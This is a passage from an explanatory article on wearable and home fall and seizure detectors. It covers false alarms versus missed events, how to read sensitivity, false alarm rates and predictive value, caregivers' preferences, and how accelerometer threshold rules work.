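# False alarms and missed events in automated fall and seizure detection

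## Falls, seizures and the two errors a detector can make

A fall or seizure detector monitors a person continuously and alerts someone else when its measurements suggest that the person has fallen or is having a seizure. It may be a wristband, a pendant, a camera, a radar unit on the wall or a sensor under the mattress. Families and care homes use these devices because a fall or seizure can leave a person unable to call for help. Every detector makes two kinds of error: false alarms, when it sends an alert although no fall or seizure has occurred, and misses, when it fails to send an alert for one that has. Both depend on the threshold, which sets how strong the evidence must be before the device sends an alert, so a change that reduces one error usually increases the other.

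### Falls and the long lie

More than 14 million Americans aged 65 or over, about one in four, report a fall each year, according to *Older Adult Falls Data* (2024, revised September 2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The age-adjusted death rate from falls in this group rose from 64.7 per 100,000 in 2018 to 78.4 in 2024. The National Safety Council's *Older Adult Falls* lists 43,020 deaths in 2024 and over 3.85 million emergency department visits in 2023. But the CDC estimates that only one in ten falls causes an injury bad enough for the person to cut back on activities for a day or seek medical care.

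A detector can shorten the time a person spends on the floor after a fall, but it cannot prevent the impact. A long period on the floor by someone who cannot get up is called a long lie, and the studies gathered in *Concept of the term long lie* set the threshold anywhere from 15 minutes to days. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, used an hour. They followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all, and in 82% of the falls the person was alone. Of the 66, 80% were unable to get up without help at least once, and 30% lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. These people were very old and mostly frail. Among older people who fall in general, about one in eight reports more than an hour on the floor, according to the review *Therapy options for those affected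 by a long lie after a fall*. Injury is rarely the reason they stay there, but the long lie itself can cause dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and broken skin.

The main argument for a device that works without any decision from the person who has fallen is that people often do not use the call alarms they have. Most of the Cambridge group had a button to press. A call alarm of some kind was available in 141 of the 143 falls where the person was alone and could not get up, but in 113 of those 141 the person did not use it. Fleming and Brayne counted 38 long lies in homes with an alarm, and in 37 of them nobody pressed it. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie, raising the odds about eightfold.

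### Seizures and SUDEP

*Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio, 2026) reports that about 50 million people have epilepsy and that roughly a third of them continue to have seizures despite medication. A seizure can cause burns, fractures or drowning. A rarer danger is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), in which a person with epilepsy dies without injury or drowning and a post-mortem finds no other cause.

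Mann, Schubert-Bast and colleagues (2026), in *Current perspectives in sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)*, put the risk of SUDEP at a little over 1 death per 1,000 people with epilepsy per year. The rate is 2.6 to 4.8 per 1,000 when drugs don't control the seizures, and nearly 10 per 1,000 in Dravet syndrome, a severe genetic epilepsy that begins in infancy. Because people live with epilepsy for decades, the lifetime risk is 5% to 20%.

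The risk of SUDEP varies widely, and the pattern explains what seizure detectors are for. The strongest known risk factor is the tonic-clonic seizure, in which a person loses consciousness and the whole body stiffens, then jerks rhythmically. In a Swedish case-control study that Mann and colleagues tabulate, people who had one to three such seizures in the past year had about 20 times the odds of SUDEP of people who had none. People who lived alone had about 6 times the odds of those who shared a bedroom. For people who have convulsions and also sleep alone, *Sudden death in epilepsy* cites an odds ratio of 67. In *SUDEP update 2026*, Ryvlin and Rheims (2026) describe 407 deaths reported by third parties, of which 69% happened at night, and 63% of the people lay face down. In a Canadian series of 49 children, nobody witnessed 84% of the deaths.

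In the few deaths that hospital equipment has recorded, breathing stopped after a tonic-clonic seizure, then the heart slowed and stopped. Someone who arrives before the heart stops may be able to turn the person over, rouse them and restart their breathing. This plausibly explains why sharing a bedroom protects against SUDEP, and an alarm that wakes a parent down the hall might help in the same way. However, Mann and colleagues state that there is no direct evidence that detectors reduce SUDEP deaths. These deaths are so rare that a trial large enough to provide such evidence would be very hard to run.

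### What a seizure looks like from outside

Doctors classify seizures partly by where in the brain they begin, but for a detector the outward signs are what matter. The table's descriptions and median durations for the main seizure types follow *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025). Its examples of focal seizures come from the parent document, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*.

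| Seizure type | What an observer sees | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic-clonic | The whole body stiffens, then jerks rhythmically; the jerks slow down and stop; the person is unconscious | 80 seconds |
| Tonic | Stiffening, sometimes with a cry and raised arms; in sleep, perhaps only the eyes rolling up | 8 seconds |
| Atonic | Muscles go slack; the head drops or the person collapses | 1 second |
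| Myoclonic | One or several sudden jerks, often of the arms | Under a tenth of a second per jerk |
| Absence | A blank stare and a pause in activity, then an immediate return to it | 7 seconds |
| Focal, with observable signs | For example lip smacking, fumbling hands, no answer when spoken to | Varies |
| Focal, without observable signs | Nothing; the person may see coloured dots or feel that familiar music is playing | Varies |

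A focal seizure, which begins in one part of the brain, can spread and become tonic-clonic. Night-time detectors often target major motor seizures, a wider class that includes tonic-clonic seizures and others with strong movement. The seizures in the last rows of the table produce little or nothing that a motion sensor can measure. Someone who has an atonic seizure while standing will fall, and a fall detector may sound without indicating that a seizure was the cause.

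People with epilepsy do not reliably report their own seizures. Mohamed and colleagues cite a study in which patients failed to report 55.5% of recorded seizures, and 85.8% of those that occurred in sleep. Relatives can miss seizures too, because tonic seizures during sleep can be very slight, as Beniczky and colleagues note.

### One alarm, from sensor to helper

Suppose a woman with epilepsy goes to bed wearing a wristband. An accelerometer in the band measures her arm's movement many times a second. An algorithm, running on the band or on a phone beside the bed, scores how closely the last several seconds of movement resemble a seizure. If the score passes a threshold, the phone sends an alert to a second phone in her brother's room. He wakes, reads it, and goes to her. Other devices follow much the same steps with different measurements, such as the electrocardiogram in *Seizure detection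 using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*.

Any of these steps can fail. The band may be on the charger, or too loose to give a clean signal. The movement may be too slight to cross the threshold, or her arm may be trapped under her body. The phone may have lost its connection. Her brother may be out, or may have muted the alert after a run of false ones. Downtime is any time when the device is unworn, uncharged, disconnected or otherwise unable to detect. Its causes were ordinary among users of push-button alarms in Cambridge. One participant had put the pendant on the bedside table before undressing, fell, and lay there all night. Another's pendant had stopped working after a power cut. A third fell on the pavement and assumed, without trying, that the alarm would not work out there. Cameras and radar don't need to be worn, but they have a limited field of view, so time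 spent in the next room is also downtime.

Finally, the person who responds must be able to help. Fleming and Brayne recorded ten falls in which another person was present but took between five minutes and an hour to get the faller up.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

At any moment an event is happening or it is not, and the detector sounds or it does not. That gives four combinations.

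| | Event happened | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

Suppose a man falls ten times in a year, and his detector catches eight of the falls and gives 52 false alarms.

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches, or true alarms ÷ (true alarms + misses). Here it is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, or 20%.

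The false alarm rate is the number of alarms without a target event per unit of monitored time, such as 52 a year or one a week. It needs a unit, and it counts only the time when the device is monitoring the wearer. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, reviewed 22 studies that used real falls and found only three that reported how long participants wore the device. The averages were 8, 14 and 24 hours a day. If a device worn for eight hours a day gives one false alarm per calendar day, its rate is three per 24 monitored hours.

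Positive predictive value, which many papers call precision, is the share of alarms that are true: true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms). For this man it is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13%. It is the measure closest to what his daughter experiences when her phone rings. It drops as events become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

Detection latency is the time from the start of the event to the alarm. A minute's difference hardly matters for a long lie, but it might after a tonic-clonic seizure. The international guideline that *Seizure Detection Devices* summarises recommends wearable detectors for tonic-clonic seizures where an alarm can bring help within five minutes. Those five minutes have to include the latency and the time the helper takes to wake up and walk to the person.

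All of these figures depend on a reference standard, an independent record of what happened. For seizures, the best standard is video combined with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. If the reference is a diary kept by someone who sleeps through most night-time seizures, a correct alarm for an unrecorded seizure counts as false, and a missed seizure that nobody noticed is left out of the count.

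### Why specificity misleads

Many studies also report specificity, the share of non-events for which the detector stays silent, calculated as correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms). This makes sense in a laboratory because the number of non-events is known. For example, a volunteer might follow a script of 20 falls and 40 other movements, such as sitting down hard.

At home, the day has to be divided into intervals before anyone can count the times a person did not fall, and the count depends on how long the intervals are. For example, if a detector gives exactly one false alarm in a week without falls, the number of non-falls it classified correctly depends on whether the week is divided into minutes or hours.

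| Length of each window | Windows in the week | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 85.7% |
| 1 hour | 168 | 99.4% |
| 1 minute | 10,080 | 99.99% |
| 1 second | 604,800 | 99.9998% |

Every row describes the same device over the same week. A detector advertised as having 99.99% specificity per one-minute window would sound falsely about once a week (10,080 windows × 0.0001 ≈ 1). Some families would accept that and others would not, but they can't judge this from the percentage alone.

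Accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector gets right, is an even worse measure. If the woman falls once that week, a detector that never raises an alarm is still right in 99.99% of one-minute windows.

Studies count non-falls in different ways. Broadley and colleagues found studies that used 60-second windows, one-second windows, and 2.5-second windows that overlapped, so that the same movement counted more than once. One team based its calculations on an assumed thirty "fall-like" events a day. Another ran its tests under two definitions of a non-fall and got a specificity of 0.83 to 0.91 with the stricter definition and at least 0.98 with the looser one. Rounding adds further uncertainty. A reported specificity of 0.99 over 3,466 non-falls could mean anywhere from 18 to 51 false alarms.

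Broadley and colleagues considered calculating specificity by counting only non-falls that resemble falls, such as dropping into a chair. They concluded that this would require an automatic detector of fall-like movements, probably no easier to build than the fall detector under test. They instead recommend sensitivity, positive predictive value, and the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of the two. None of these requires a count of non-events, and neither does the false alarm rate. But in many papers "false positive rate" means one minus specificity, which does require that count.

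### The stages of testing

Sándor Beniczky and Philippe Ryvlin proposed the scale from 0 to 4 that epilepsy researchers use to grade studies of seizure detectors. A phase 0 study can use old recordings to test whether an idea works at all, according to *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy*. Phase 1 is proof of principle, typically in a small group of patients. Phase 2 tests a purpose-built device in more people and also looks at its safety.

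Phase 3 is much stricter. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* lists its requirements as at least 20 patients who have seizures during the study, at least 30 recorded seizures, more than one centre, detection in real time, and video-EEG as the reference standard. The researchers must also fix the algorithm and its threshold beforehand, so that they can't try many thresholds on the finished data and publish the one that gave the best results. The need for video-EEG generally keeps these studies in epilepsy monitoring units, hospital wards that record patients around the clock. Phase 4 studies take place in daily life, with a large group of patients at several sites.

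Much published work is near the bottom of this scale. The systematic review *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection* covered 21 studies of detection from heart rate and other involuntary body signals. Three were phase 0, 17 were phase 1 and one was phase 2. Ten had trained and tested the algorithm on the same recordings, so their results don't show how well it would work on new ones.

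Fall researchers have no agreed sequence of testing stages like this one. They usually begin with simulated falls, in which volunteers fall deliberately onto a mat, because real falls take so long to collect. At one fall per person every three years, recording 100 falls takes about 100,000 days. Some teams then run their algorithms over recordings of real-world falls. Few go on to give people a working alarm. Only four of the 22 studies that Broadley and colleagues reviewed had done so. The other 18 analysed stored data, so problems such as a lost phone signal or an alarm waking someone could not arise.

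## Deciding which events matter and how many false alarms are acceptable

Before looking at test results, anyone choosing a detector needs to decide which events should set it off and how serious a false alarm or a missed event would be for the people involved. A published sensitivity can't replace either decision. It is the share of events the device detected among those the researchers chose to count, and a family may want to count different ones.

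### What counts as a fall or a seizure

A common research definition of a fall is an unexpected event in which a person comes to rest on the ground, floor or a lower level. This includes a slow slide out of an armchair. *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* (Scheurer, Koch and colleagues, 2019) cites both this definition and one under which a fall takes less than a second, which excludes the slow slide. The difference matters for the paper's detector, a small motion sensor stuck to the torso with a plaster, because it looks for a rapid drop and an impact. The paper leaves gradual slides from a chair or wheelchair to a future version. But someone who has slid to the floor may be just as unable to get up as someone who fell quickly. A family worried about a person lying on the floor for a long time should therefore count slides, and should expect more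 misses than a test without slides would suggest.

Narrowing the target can raise the measured detection rate. The sensor caught 16 of 20 recorded falls (80%), but it caught every fall when Scheurer and colleagues counted only those with consequences. They argue that harmful falls have harder impacts and are easier to detect. They may be right, but the narrower target has to apply to alarms as well, so an alarm for a fall from which the person got straight up, unhurt, becomes a false one. Injury is also a poor guide to who needs help, since it is rarely what keeps people on the floor. If the purpose is to prevent long lies, a better target is a fall after which the person is still on the floor a minute or two later. Waiting that long before sounding an alarm is acceptable.

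Seizures are usually divided into major and minor. In *Parental preferences for seizure detection devices*, van Westrhenen, Wijnen and Thijs (2022) call a seizure major if it carries one of four risks: SUDEP (tonic-clonic seizures), trouble breathing (generalised tonic seizures lasting more than 30 seconds), injury (seizures with violent movement), or a seizure state that does not stop by itself (clusters of minor seizures). Clusters are difficult for a detector to handle because no single seizure in the cluster would justify an alarm.

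Whether an alarm is false depends on which events the user wants to know about. A recent hospital study of EpiWatch, a smartwatch app that detects tonic-clonic seizures, recorded 56 false alarms. According to HealthDay's *EpiWatch app has high sensitivity for detecting tonic clonic seizures*, every false alarm during sleep was associated with seizure activity. Those alarms would be false to a night nurse who wants to hear only about tonic-clonic seizures but correct to a mother who wants to know about any seizure. By the mother's standard, though, the app would also have missed every minor seizure that did not trigger an alarm.

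Caregivers can disagree about which seizures should trigger an alarm. In a group session described in *Seizure Detection Devices*, three night-shift workers from a Dutch residential facility met two mothers of children with epilepsy. The workers, who look after several people at once, wanted alarms only for dangerous seizures, though one remembered a client who could not fall asleep again after a minor seizure unless someone comforted him. One of the mothers wanted to know about every seizure, because minor ones affect her child's behaviour the next day, especially when they cluster. The group suggested a loud buzzer for major seizures and a quiet notification for minor ones.

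### How many of the alarms will be true

Once the target is fixed, a short formula gives the share of alarms that will be true for a particular person. Suppose the person has *r* events per unit of time, and the detector has sensitivity *S* and gives *F* false alarms per unit of time. Over a period of length *T* the person will have, on average, *r* × *T* events, and the detector will catch *S* × *r* × *T* of them. It will also give *F* × *T* false alarms. In the positive predictive value (PPV), *T* then cancels:

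PPV = (*S* × *r* × *T*) / (*S* × *r* × *T* + *F* × *T*) = *S* × *r* / (*S* × *r* + *F*)

Both rates must be in the same unit of monitored time.

The prototype in *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015) had 80% sensitivity and 0.049 false alarms an hour. The plaster sensor that Scheurer and colleagues tested also had 80% sensitivity, but 0.17 false alarms a week. If a woman who falls twice a year wore either sensor day and night, it would detect 1.6 of her falls a year on average. The prototype would produce about 429 false alarms a year (0.049 × 24 × 365), and the plaster sensor about 9 (0.17 × 52).

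For seizures, *Real-World Performance of an FDA-Cleared Seizure Detector* (Chen, Bistoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a wristband worn in daily life had a sensitivity of 0.94 and gave 0.24 false alarms a day. The table applies these figures to a person with one tonic-clonic seizure a month and to another with one a week.

| Person | Detector | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
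|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls a year | 80%, 0.049 false alarms an hour | 1.6 | 429 | 0.4% |
| Two falls a year | 80%, 0.17 false alarms a week | 1.6 | 9 | 15% |
| One seizure a month | 94%, 0.24 false alarms a day | 11 | 88 | 11% |
| One seizure a week | 94%, 0.24 false alarms a day | 49 | 88 | 36% |

The last two rows describe the same wristband, but its alarms are about three times as likely to be true for the person with weekly seizures. A predictive value from a study therefore transfers badly to people with a different event rate. In the plaster sensor's own test, 57% of alarms were true, rather than 15%, because the participants were high-risk care-home residents and the sensor recorded falls at a rate of about 14 per person per year.

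When events are rare, better sensitivity hardly improves the predictive value. If the wristband caught every seizure, the share of true alarms for the person with monthly seizures would rise from 11.4% to 12%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to about 20%. In newer results reported by the American Academy of Neurology, EpiWatch caught 46 of 47 seizures in hospital, with 0.08 false alarms a day. At those rates, 29% of alarms would be true for someone with a seizure a month and 64% for someone with one a week, but a person with one seizure a year would get 29 false alarms for each true one. These are hospital rates, and people at home may do more of the things that set the app off.

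False alarm rates also varied widely between wearers. Of the 35 people in the study by Chen and colleagues, 11% had no false alarms and 69% had no more than one every five days, so a minority with many false alarms raised the average. Someone with one false alarm every ten days and one seizure a month could expect about 24% of alarms to be true. Only 8.3% of the false alarms came at night. If participants wore the band as much by night as by day, a father who relies on it only while his daughter sleeps would be woken by a false alarm about once in 50 nights. If all her monthly seizures happened in her sleep, about 60% of his alarms would be true.

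The formula can also set a limit on false alarms. For at least half the alarms to be true, *F* must be no larger than *S* × *r*, the rate of true alarms. For the person with monthly seizures, the limit is about one false alarm a month. For the woman who falls twice a year, it is 1.6 a year, and both fall sensors produce far more than that.

Half is an arbitrary threshold, however, and a low predictive value is not always a reason to reject a device. If someone has one seizure every three years, almost any detector will give mostly false alarms, but two false alarms a year won't bother anyone much. A family needs the false alarm rate to know how often the device will disturb them, and the predictive value to know how seriously to take an alarm.

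### Five uses for the same seizure detector

How accurate a detector must be depends on what people do with its output. Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors* by simulating very large numbers of patients, which let them study the effects of missed seizures without harming anyone.

The researchers first used a program that generates realistic seizure diaries, which gave them a true record of every seizure. The simulated patients differ widely in how often they have seizures, their risk rises and falls in cycles, and their seizures sometimes come in clusters. The researchers then ran these records through simulated detectors that missed some seizures and added false alarms at a set rate. They varied the sensitivity from 50% to 100% and the false alarm rate from none to several a day. They also compared external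 wearables with implants, which can detect seizures that show only in the brain's electrical activity. As a baseline, they modelled a patient's own diary as a detector with 50% sensitivity and no false alarms.

| Use | What the detector's output decides | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Who can enrol, and whether the drug beats placebo | A wide range does as well as diaries or better; implants do best |
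| Adjusting medication | Whether a doctor adds or removes drugs every three months | A wide range; up to one false alarm a day still gives fewer seizures than diaries do |
| Preventing injury | Whether someone steps in during a dangerous seizure | High sensitivity |
| Preventing SUDEP | Whether someone comes after a potentially fatal seizure | High sensitivity |
| Treating clusters | Whether the patient takes a rescue drug after repeated seizures | High sensitivity; false alarms make little difference |

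The first two uses tolerate errors partly because they depend on counts. If a device is known to give about 20 false alarms in three months, a doctor can subtract 20 from the total. Goldenholz and colleagues built this correction into both simulations, and it greatly improved the results. The simulated drug trial also tolerated low sensitivity because patients needed at least four detected seizures a month to enrol. With a detector that missed many seizures, only patients who had even more of them qualified, so the trial kept most of its statistical power, but suitable patients were harder to find. In the simulated clinic, false alarms led doctors to prescribe more drugs, and wearables generally resulted in a heavier drug burden than diaries did.

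A parent woken by an alarm at three in the morning can't make this correction, because the expected number of false alarms doesn't identify which alarms are false.

Sensitivity mattered most in the three emergency uses. Goldenholz and colleagues gave each simulated patient a SUDEP risk that depended on recent tonic-clonic seizures: 1.2 deaths per 1,000 patient-years at baseline, 6.1 with one or two such seizures in the past year, and 18 with three or more. They assumed that a patient would survive if the wearable detected the seizure that would otherwise have been fatal. A wearable with 50% sensitivity prevented 51% of the deaths, and one with 90% sensitivity prevented 91%. The results for injuries were similar.

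The model could not test whether false alarms do harm in emergencies. It assumed that caregivers always responded in time, rescue always worked and patients never took the device off, so a false alarm could not cause a death or an injury. The injury figures come from runs with no false alarms. Goldenholz and colleagues say that perfect rescue is too optimistic and that their SUDEP results are an upper limit. They also expect users' patience to limit the acceptable false alarm rate, whatever the device is used for. The simulation does show that a device good enough for counting seizures may be inadequate for summoning help, and vice versa.

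### What parents chose

Earlier surveys had mostly asked people about misses and false alarms separately, and many respondents said they wanted every seizure caught and hardly any false alarms. Van Westrhenen, Wijnen and Thijs instead asked Dutch-speaking parents of children with epilepsy to choose among six hypothetical detectors, where higher sensitivity came with more false alarms. They converted the percentages into counts based on how often the child had seizures. For example, a parent whose child had one seizure a day could choose four missed seizures and no false alarms a week, or three missed seizures and one false alarm.

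The percentages below are the ones in the questionnaire. The other columns follow from them by arithmetic, for every ten seizures.

| Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Seizures missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms to catch one more seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 5 | 0 | – |
| 60% | 83% | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 67% | 3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 50% | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 33% | 1 | 18 | 10 |
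| 100% | 17% | 0 | 50 | 32 |

Fifty-five parents answered. The most popular choice was 80% sensitivity with half of the alarms true (29% of parents), followed by 90% with a third true (24%). So these parents leaned towards catching seizures, but would accept only so many false alarms to do it. For every ten seizures, someone who picks the 90% device over the 80% one accepts ten more false alarms to catch one more seizure, but declines another 32 to catch the last one.

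How well the wristband in the earlier example does on this scale depends on how often the child has seizures. For a child who has one seizure a week, it would give about 17 false alarms per ten seizures and miss fewer than one of the ten, which is slightly better than the 90% option. For a child who has one a month, it would give about 73 false alarms per ten seizures, more than any option the parents saw.

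Parents of children with fewer seizures were more willing to accept a low predictive value for high sensitivity, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). Van Westrhenen and colleagues suggest that when seizures are frequent, even a fairly precise device sounds so often that it becomes a burden. Parents who had used a detector made much the same choices as those who had not, which is some reassurance that the answers didn't just reflect inexperience, although the groups were small.

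The main part of the study was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between pairs of made-up products and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. Each of 49 parents compared 12 pairs of devices. The devices differed in five features: how the family starts using the device, which seizures trigger an alarm, what measurements the parent can see, whether there is video or sound, and whether the algorithm adapts to the child. Sensitivity was not one of the features compared. One pair was a repeat, and 45 of the 49 parents gave the same answer both times.

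How parents would start using the device had the most influence. They strongly preferred to consult a neurologist first and strongly disliked a two-week test in a clinic, even though the test could show how many false alarms their own child would cause. Adaptation to the child came second, preferably by letting parents mark alarms as right or wrong. Parents also wanted alarms for minor as well as major seizures, which would lower the accuracy of most devices. The sample was small, and one rule of thumb for this study design calls for 273 people, so the order of the features is less certain than that each mattered.

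van Andel, Leijten and colleagues (2015), in *What Makes a Good Home-Based Nocturnal Seizure Detector?*, had come at the question from the other end, while a Dutch consortium was still designing a detector. Their method, value-sensitive design, identifies what the people affected by a technology care about and relates it to specific design decisions. An ethicist followed the consortium's meetings and emails and drew out five values: health, trust, reliability, accessibility and autonomy. Twenty-one people then ranked them. Health came first, followed by reliability and trust, and autonomy came last. But only five of the 21 were family caregivers and none had epilepsy, which may explain why autonomy did so badly.

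The comments are more informative than the ranking. Families hoped to sleep better, with parents and children in their own rooms. Caregivers wanted to know about seizures in the night to help them interpret a difficult day, because a child who is tired and resistant after seizures needs different handling from one who is just being stubborn. Some parents also wanted an alarm for pauses in breathing or low blood oxygen. The engineers had found no evidence that monitoring these improved seizure detection, but many families already used oxygen meters at night and trusted them. Van Andel and colleagues concluded that this trust can't simply be dismissed on technical grounds, since caregivers won't use a detector they don't trust. They also noted a drawback of very sensitive detection that a false alarm rate doesn't measure. Parents may learn that their child has far more seizures than they thought,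 when no treatment is left to try.

### Which error is worse?

The case for favouring sensitivity is that a missed tonic-clonic seizure can end in death, while a false alarm usually means somebody loses a few minutes of sleep. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, a detector should sound whenever the probability of a real event is above 1 / (1 + *k*). With *k* at 100, that is about 1%, so a device can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. In the example of monthly seizures, the wristband catches 11 seizures a year and gives 88 false alarms, and at 100 to 1 the benefit far outweighs the harm. The argument is stronger where checking is easy. Scheurer and colleagues considered 0.17 false alarms a week acceptable in a care home, where staff are always on hand and can check quickly. All five caregivers in the Dutch group session preferred false alarms to missing a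 dangerous seizure, and one of the professionals said she did not mind running for nothing.

Even if a missed fall is counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm (*k* = 100), the fall sensor does more harm than good, because it gives 429 false alarms a year and catches only 1.6 falls. Nobody knows the right value of *k*. Most seizures and falls end without serious harm, so a miss is usually much less harmful than the worst case. The parents' choices imply values of roughly 5 to 10 for those who picked the 80% device and 10 to 32 for those who picked the 90% device.

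False alarms cause misses, so the case for limiting them does not depend on lost sleep mattering as much as a life. The calculation above treats each alarm as a separate event with fixed consequences, but people respond differently once they learn that a device is usually wrong. Bruno, Viana and colleagues (2020), in *Seizure detection at home*, argue that frequent false alarms lead people either to ignore the alarms or to stop using the device. Ignoring them is a form of alarm fatigue, a slower or rarer response after many false alarms. The protection a device provides therefore depends on its sensitivity multiplied by the chance that it is on and that somebody responds. In an invented example, a detector that catches 95% of seizures but gets a response to only 60% of its alarms brings help to 57% of seizures. One that catches 85% and gets a response to 90% brings help to 77%. On this view,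 the more sensitive device is more dangerous, but its test results would not show this.

*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* reports that false alarms from things like brushing teeth or preparing food can also cause patients and families significant anxiety. It puts the share of true alerts from one widely used wristband at only about 15%.

Both arguments concern the number of events that somebody reaches in time, but they rest on different assumptions about how quickly responses decline as false alarms accumulate. Evidence on how caregivers respond has to settle this. The case for sensitivity is much stronger if caregivers keep responding at the false alarm rates a device actually produces, but it fails if their responses drop sharply, because extra sensitivity would then reduce the number of events reached in time.

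How many false alarms are acceptable also depends heavily on what each alarm triggers. Bruno and colleagues give the extreme example of an implanted stimulator that responds to abnormal brain activity with a small electrical pulse. In its main trial, the typical device stimulated about 2,800 times a day in people who reported about nine seizures a month. They did not mind because they could not feel the pulses, and the treatment worked. By contrast, Scheurer and colleagues judged that 0.17 false alarms a week, harmless in a care home, was too many for a private home, where a relative may have to travel a long way to check. A video link would reduce that burden, since the relative could look before setting out.

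Some false alarms can also be avoided without reducing sensitivity when it matters most. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* analysed 2,876 alarms from a night-time armband worn by 65 children and found that 30% of the false ones came between six and nine in the morning, when children are waking up. A stricter threshold for those hours might remove many of them without affecting detection during the rest of the night, though it could also miss seizures that happen on waking.

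A household can write down its requirements in a few lines. Suppose a man falls about twice a year and his daughter lives an hour's drive away. She wants to know about any fall, including a slide from his chair, that leaves him on the floor for more than two minutes. She thinks she could manage four wasted journeys a year, so she needs a false alarm rate of at most 0.08 a week, less than half that of the better of the two fall sensors. At that rate and 80% sensitivity, about 29% of her alarms would be true. If a neighbour with a key agreed to check first, she could accept three or four times as many false alarms.

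## How wearable devices recognise a fall or a seizure

All wearable fall detectors and most wearable seizure detectors work indirectly, by measuring a sign that usually accompanies the event, such as sudden movement, sweating or a racing heart. A detector therefore tends to miss events without that sign, and everyday activities that produce the same sign can set it off. Most wearable fall detectors, for example, rely on detecting a jolt, so they have trouble detecting a slow slide out of a chair, which hardly produces one.

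### A fall on an accelerometer trace

Most wearable fall detectors rely on an accelerometer, in effect a tiny weight on springs. When the wearer is still, the springs hold the weight up against gravity and the sensor reads 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared). In free fall the weight and its casing drop together, the springs have nothing to hold up, and the reading approaches zero. The sensor measures along three axes at right angles, and most algorithms combine the three readings into one magnitude:

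*A* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

*A* is the same whichever way round the sensor sits, so a belt that has twisted a little does no harm.

A hard fall from standing leaves a trace with four parts. As the person loses support, *A* dips below 1 g, usually for less than half a second. It spikes at impact, often with smaller peaks as other parts of the body land. The posture then changes, so that gravity pulls across the trunk instead of along it. Finally, the person lies still and *A* stays at 1 g. *UWB Monitoring System for AAL Applications* shows the dip, the spike and the return to normal in a recording of a falling test manikin.

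A threshold algorithm turns these parts into rules. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, compared thirteen published algorithms, all for sensors on the waist or trunk. A typical one sounds the alarm if three things happen in order:

1. *A* falls below 0.6 g.
2. Within one second, *A* rises above 2 g.
3. Two seconds after the impact, the reading along the trunk, averaged over 0.4 seconds, is 0.5 g or less.

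The 2 g value comes from a similar algorithm used for comparison in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020). The third rule checks whether the person is lying down. The accelerometer reads 1 g along the length of the trunk when the person is upright and 0 when the trunk is horizontal, so 0.5 g corresponds to a lean of 60 degrees from vertical. Some algorithms also require a minimum downward speed, such as 0.7 metres per second.

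Suppose the father's hips drop 45 centimetres from the seat to the floor in two seconds, speeding up steadily. His downward acceleration is 2 × 0.45 ÷ 2² = 0.225 metres per second squared, or about 0.02 g, so the sensor reads 0.98 g on the way down. He reaches the floor at 0.45 metres per second, and if the floor stops him within 2 centimetres, *A* peaks at about 1.5 g. If his back ends up against the chair, his trunk is still nearly upright. The slide satisfies none of the three rules. To satisfy the first, he would have to drop the 45 centimetres in under half a second. Loosening the rules enough to detect the slide would not work, because ordinary walking changes the reading more than the slide does.

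Dropping into a chair looks much more like a fall. If the wearer's legs give way for the last 15 centimetres, the reading falls towards zero, then rises to about 2.5 g as the cushion compresses by 10 centimetres. After a free drop of height *h*, a stop over a distance *s* gives a reading of roughly (1 + *h*/*s*) g. Only the posture rule prevents a false alarm. The table applies the three rules to some common events, for a sensor at the waist.

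| Event | Below 0.6 g? | Above 2 g? | Trunk lying? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from standing, flat on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | True alarm |
| Slow slide, ending propped against the chair | No | No | No | Miss |
| Fall onto the knees or buttocks | Yes | Yes | No | Miss |
| Fall broken by a wall, bed or sofa | Usually | Often not | Varies | Miss |
| Dropping into an upright chair | Yes | Often | No | Correct silence |
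| Flopping backwards onto a bed | Yes | Often | Yes | False alarm |

The misses in the middle rows of the table are common in real life. In 9 of the 32 falls that Bagalà and colleagues collected, the person hit a wall, bed, sofa or desk, sometimes before reaching the floor. Other people landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a walking frame, and never lay flat.

The posture rule is much less useful on the wrist, because a forearm is horizontal on an armrest as well as on the floor. If someone lets a hand drop onto a table, the wrist is briefly weightless, stops abruptly, and then lies flat and still, which satisfies all three rules. Knocking the wrist against a door frame produces an acceleration spike well above 2 g, enough to set off any detector that relies mainly on impact.

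Adding rules reduces false alarms, but a real fall may fail to meet one of them and be missed. Bagalà and colleagues tested a detector whose only rule was an impact above 1.79 g, a threshold they chose to catch every fall in their collection. It gave between 22 and 85 false alarms in 24 hours for each of three wearers. A detector that also checked posture gave about a third as many, but it missed some falls in which the person did not end up lying down.

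### What a barometer adds

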